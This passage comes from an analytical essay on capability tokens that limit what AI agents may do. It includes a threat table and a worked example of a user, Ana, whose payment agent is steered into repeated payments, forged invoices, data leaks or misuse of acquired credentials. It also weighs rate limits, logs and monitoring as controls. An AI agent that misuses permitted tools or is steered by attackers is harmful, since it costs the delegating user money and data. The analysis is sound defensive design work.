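| The issuer of root tokens is malicious, or an attacker has its signing key | Whoever runs the system must manage and replace keys |
| The enforcement point skips checks or accepts forged tokens | Enforcement points are honest and follow the algorithm |
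| An agent misuses its tools within the permitted limits | Rate limits, logs and monitoring of the agent's behavior |
| A thief steals an agent's private key | Short token lifetimes |
| An attacker extracts the model's weights, instructions or working context | Nothing, because tokens have no effect on the model itself |

The third entry is the most important for Ana because it can happen without a stolen key or faulty software. Niyikiza states that the tokens don't restrict which permitted actions an agent takes, in what order, or how many times. The tokens therefore don't prevent repeated payments, leaks that combine two permissions, or payments of forged invoices.

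The suggested controls only partly solve the problem. A rate limit of two payments a minute would stop a sudden burst but still allow 120 payments in Ana's hour. Logs help her find a bad payment after the money has gone. Monitoring might flag an unusual payee, but it relies on judgments about behavior, which bring back the false alarms and missed attacks that a strict subset rule avoids.

The list doesn't mention resources an agent acquires while working. The draft does discuss confused deputies among the threats it reduces, but warns that an agent can still be steered within the scope of its token.

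### Limiting the damage

Defenders of subset rules can accept all these failures and reply that the rules are meant to limit the damage when an agent misbehaves, not to make it behave well. Niyikiza argues that an attacker who takes over an agent gets only the authority in that agent's token. AP2's security guidance similarly claims that its constraints strictly limit the worst financial result even if the model chooses badly.

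This reply works best for a single bad request. If the payer's token allows one payment of up to 200 euros, a forged invoice can cost Ana at most 200 euros, whereas an agent with her password might empty the account. The reply is much weaker for repeated payments. A payer that can make 40 payments of 200 euros within the hour can lose 8,000 euros, so the claim about the worst financial result holds only if the mandate also has an enforced budget.

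Narrow tokens limit which data an attacker can take. An agent that can open only the third-quarter folder can't leak the payroll. But leaking one file in one message could still cause serious harm, and a limit on the number of requests would not prevent it.

Agents that persuade one another to act also stay within Ana's grant if none of them has permissions from elsewhere. But the grant does not limit what agents can do with newly acquired resources. For example, it limits the price of the rented server to 20 euros, but not what agents can do with the administrator's credential.

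The argument also works better for money than for information, because a bank may be able to recover a payment, but revoking a token can't take back a file that an outsider has already read.
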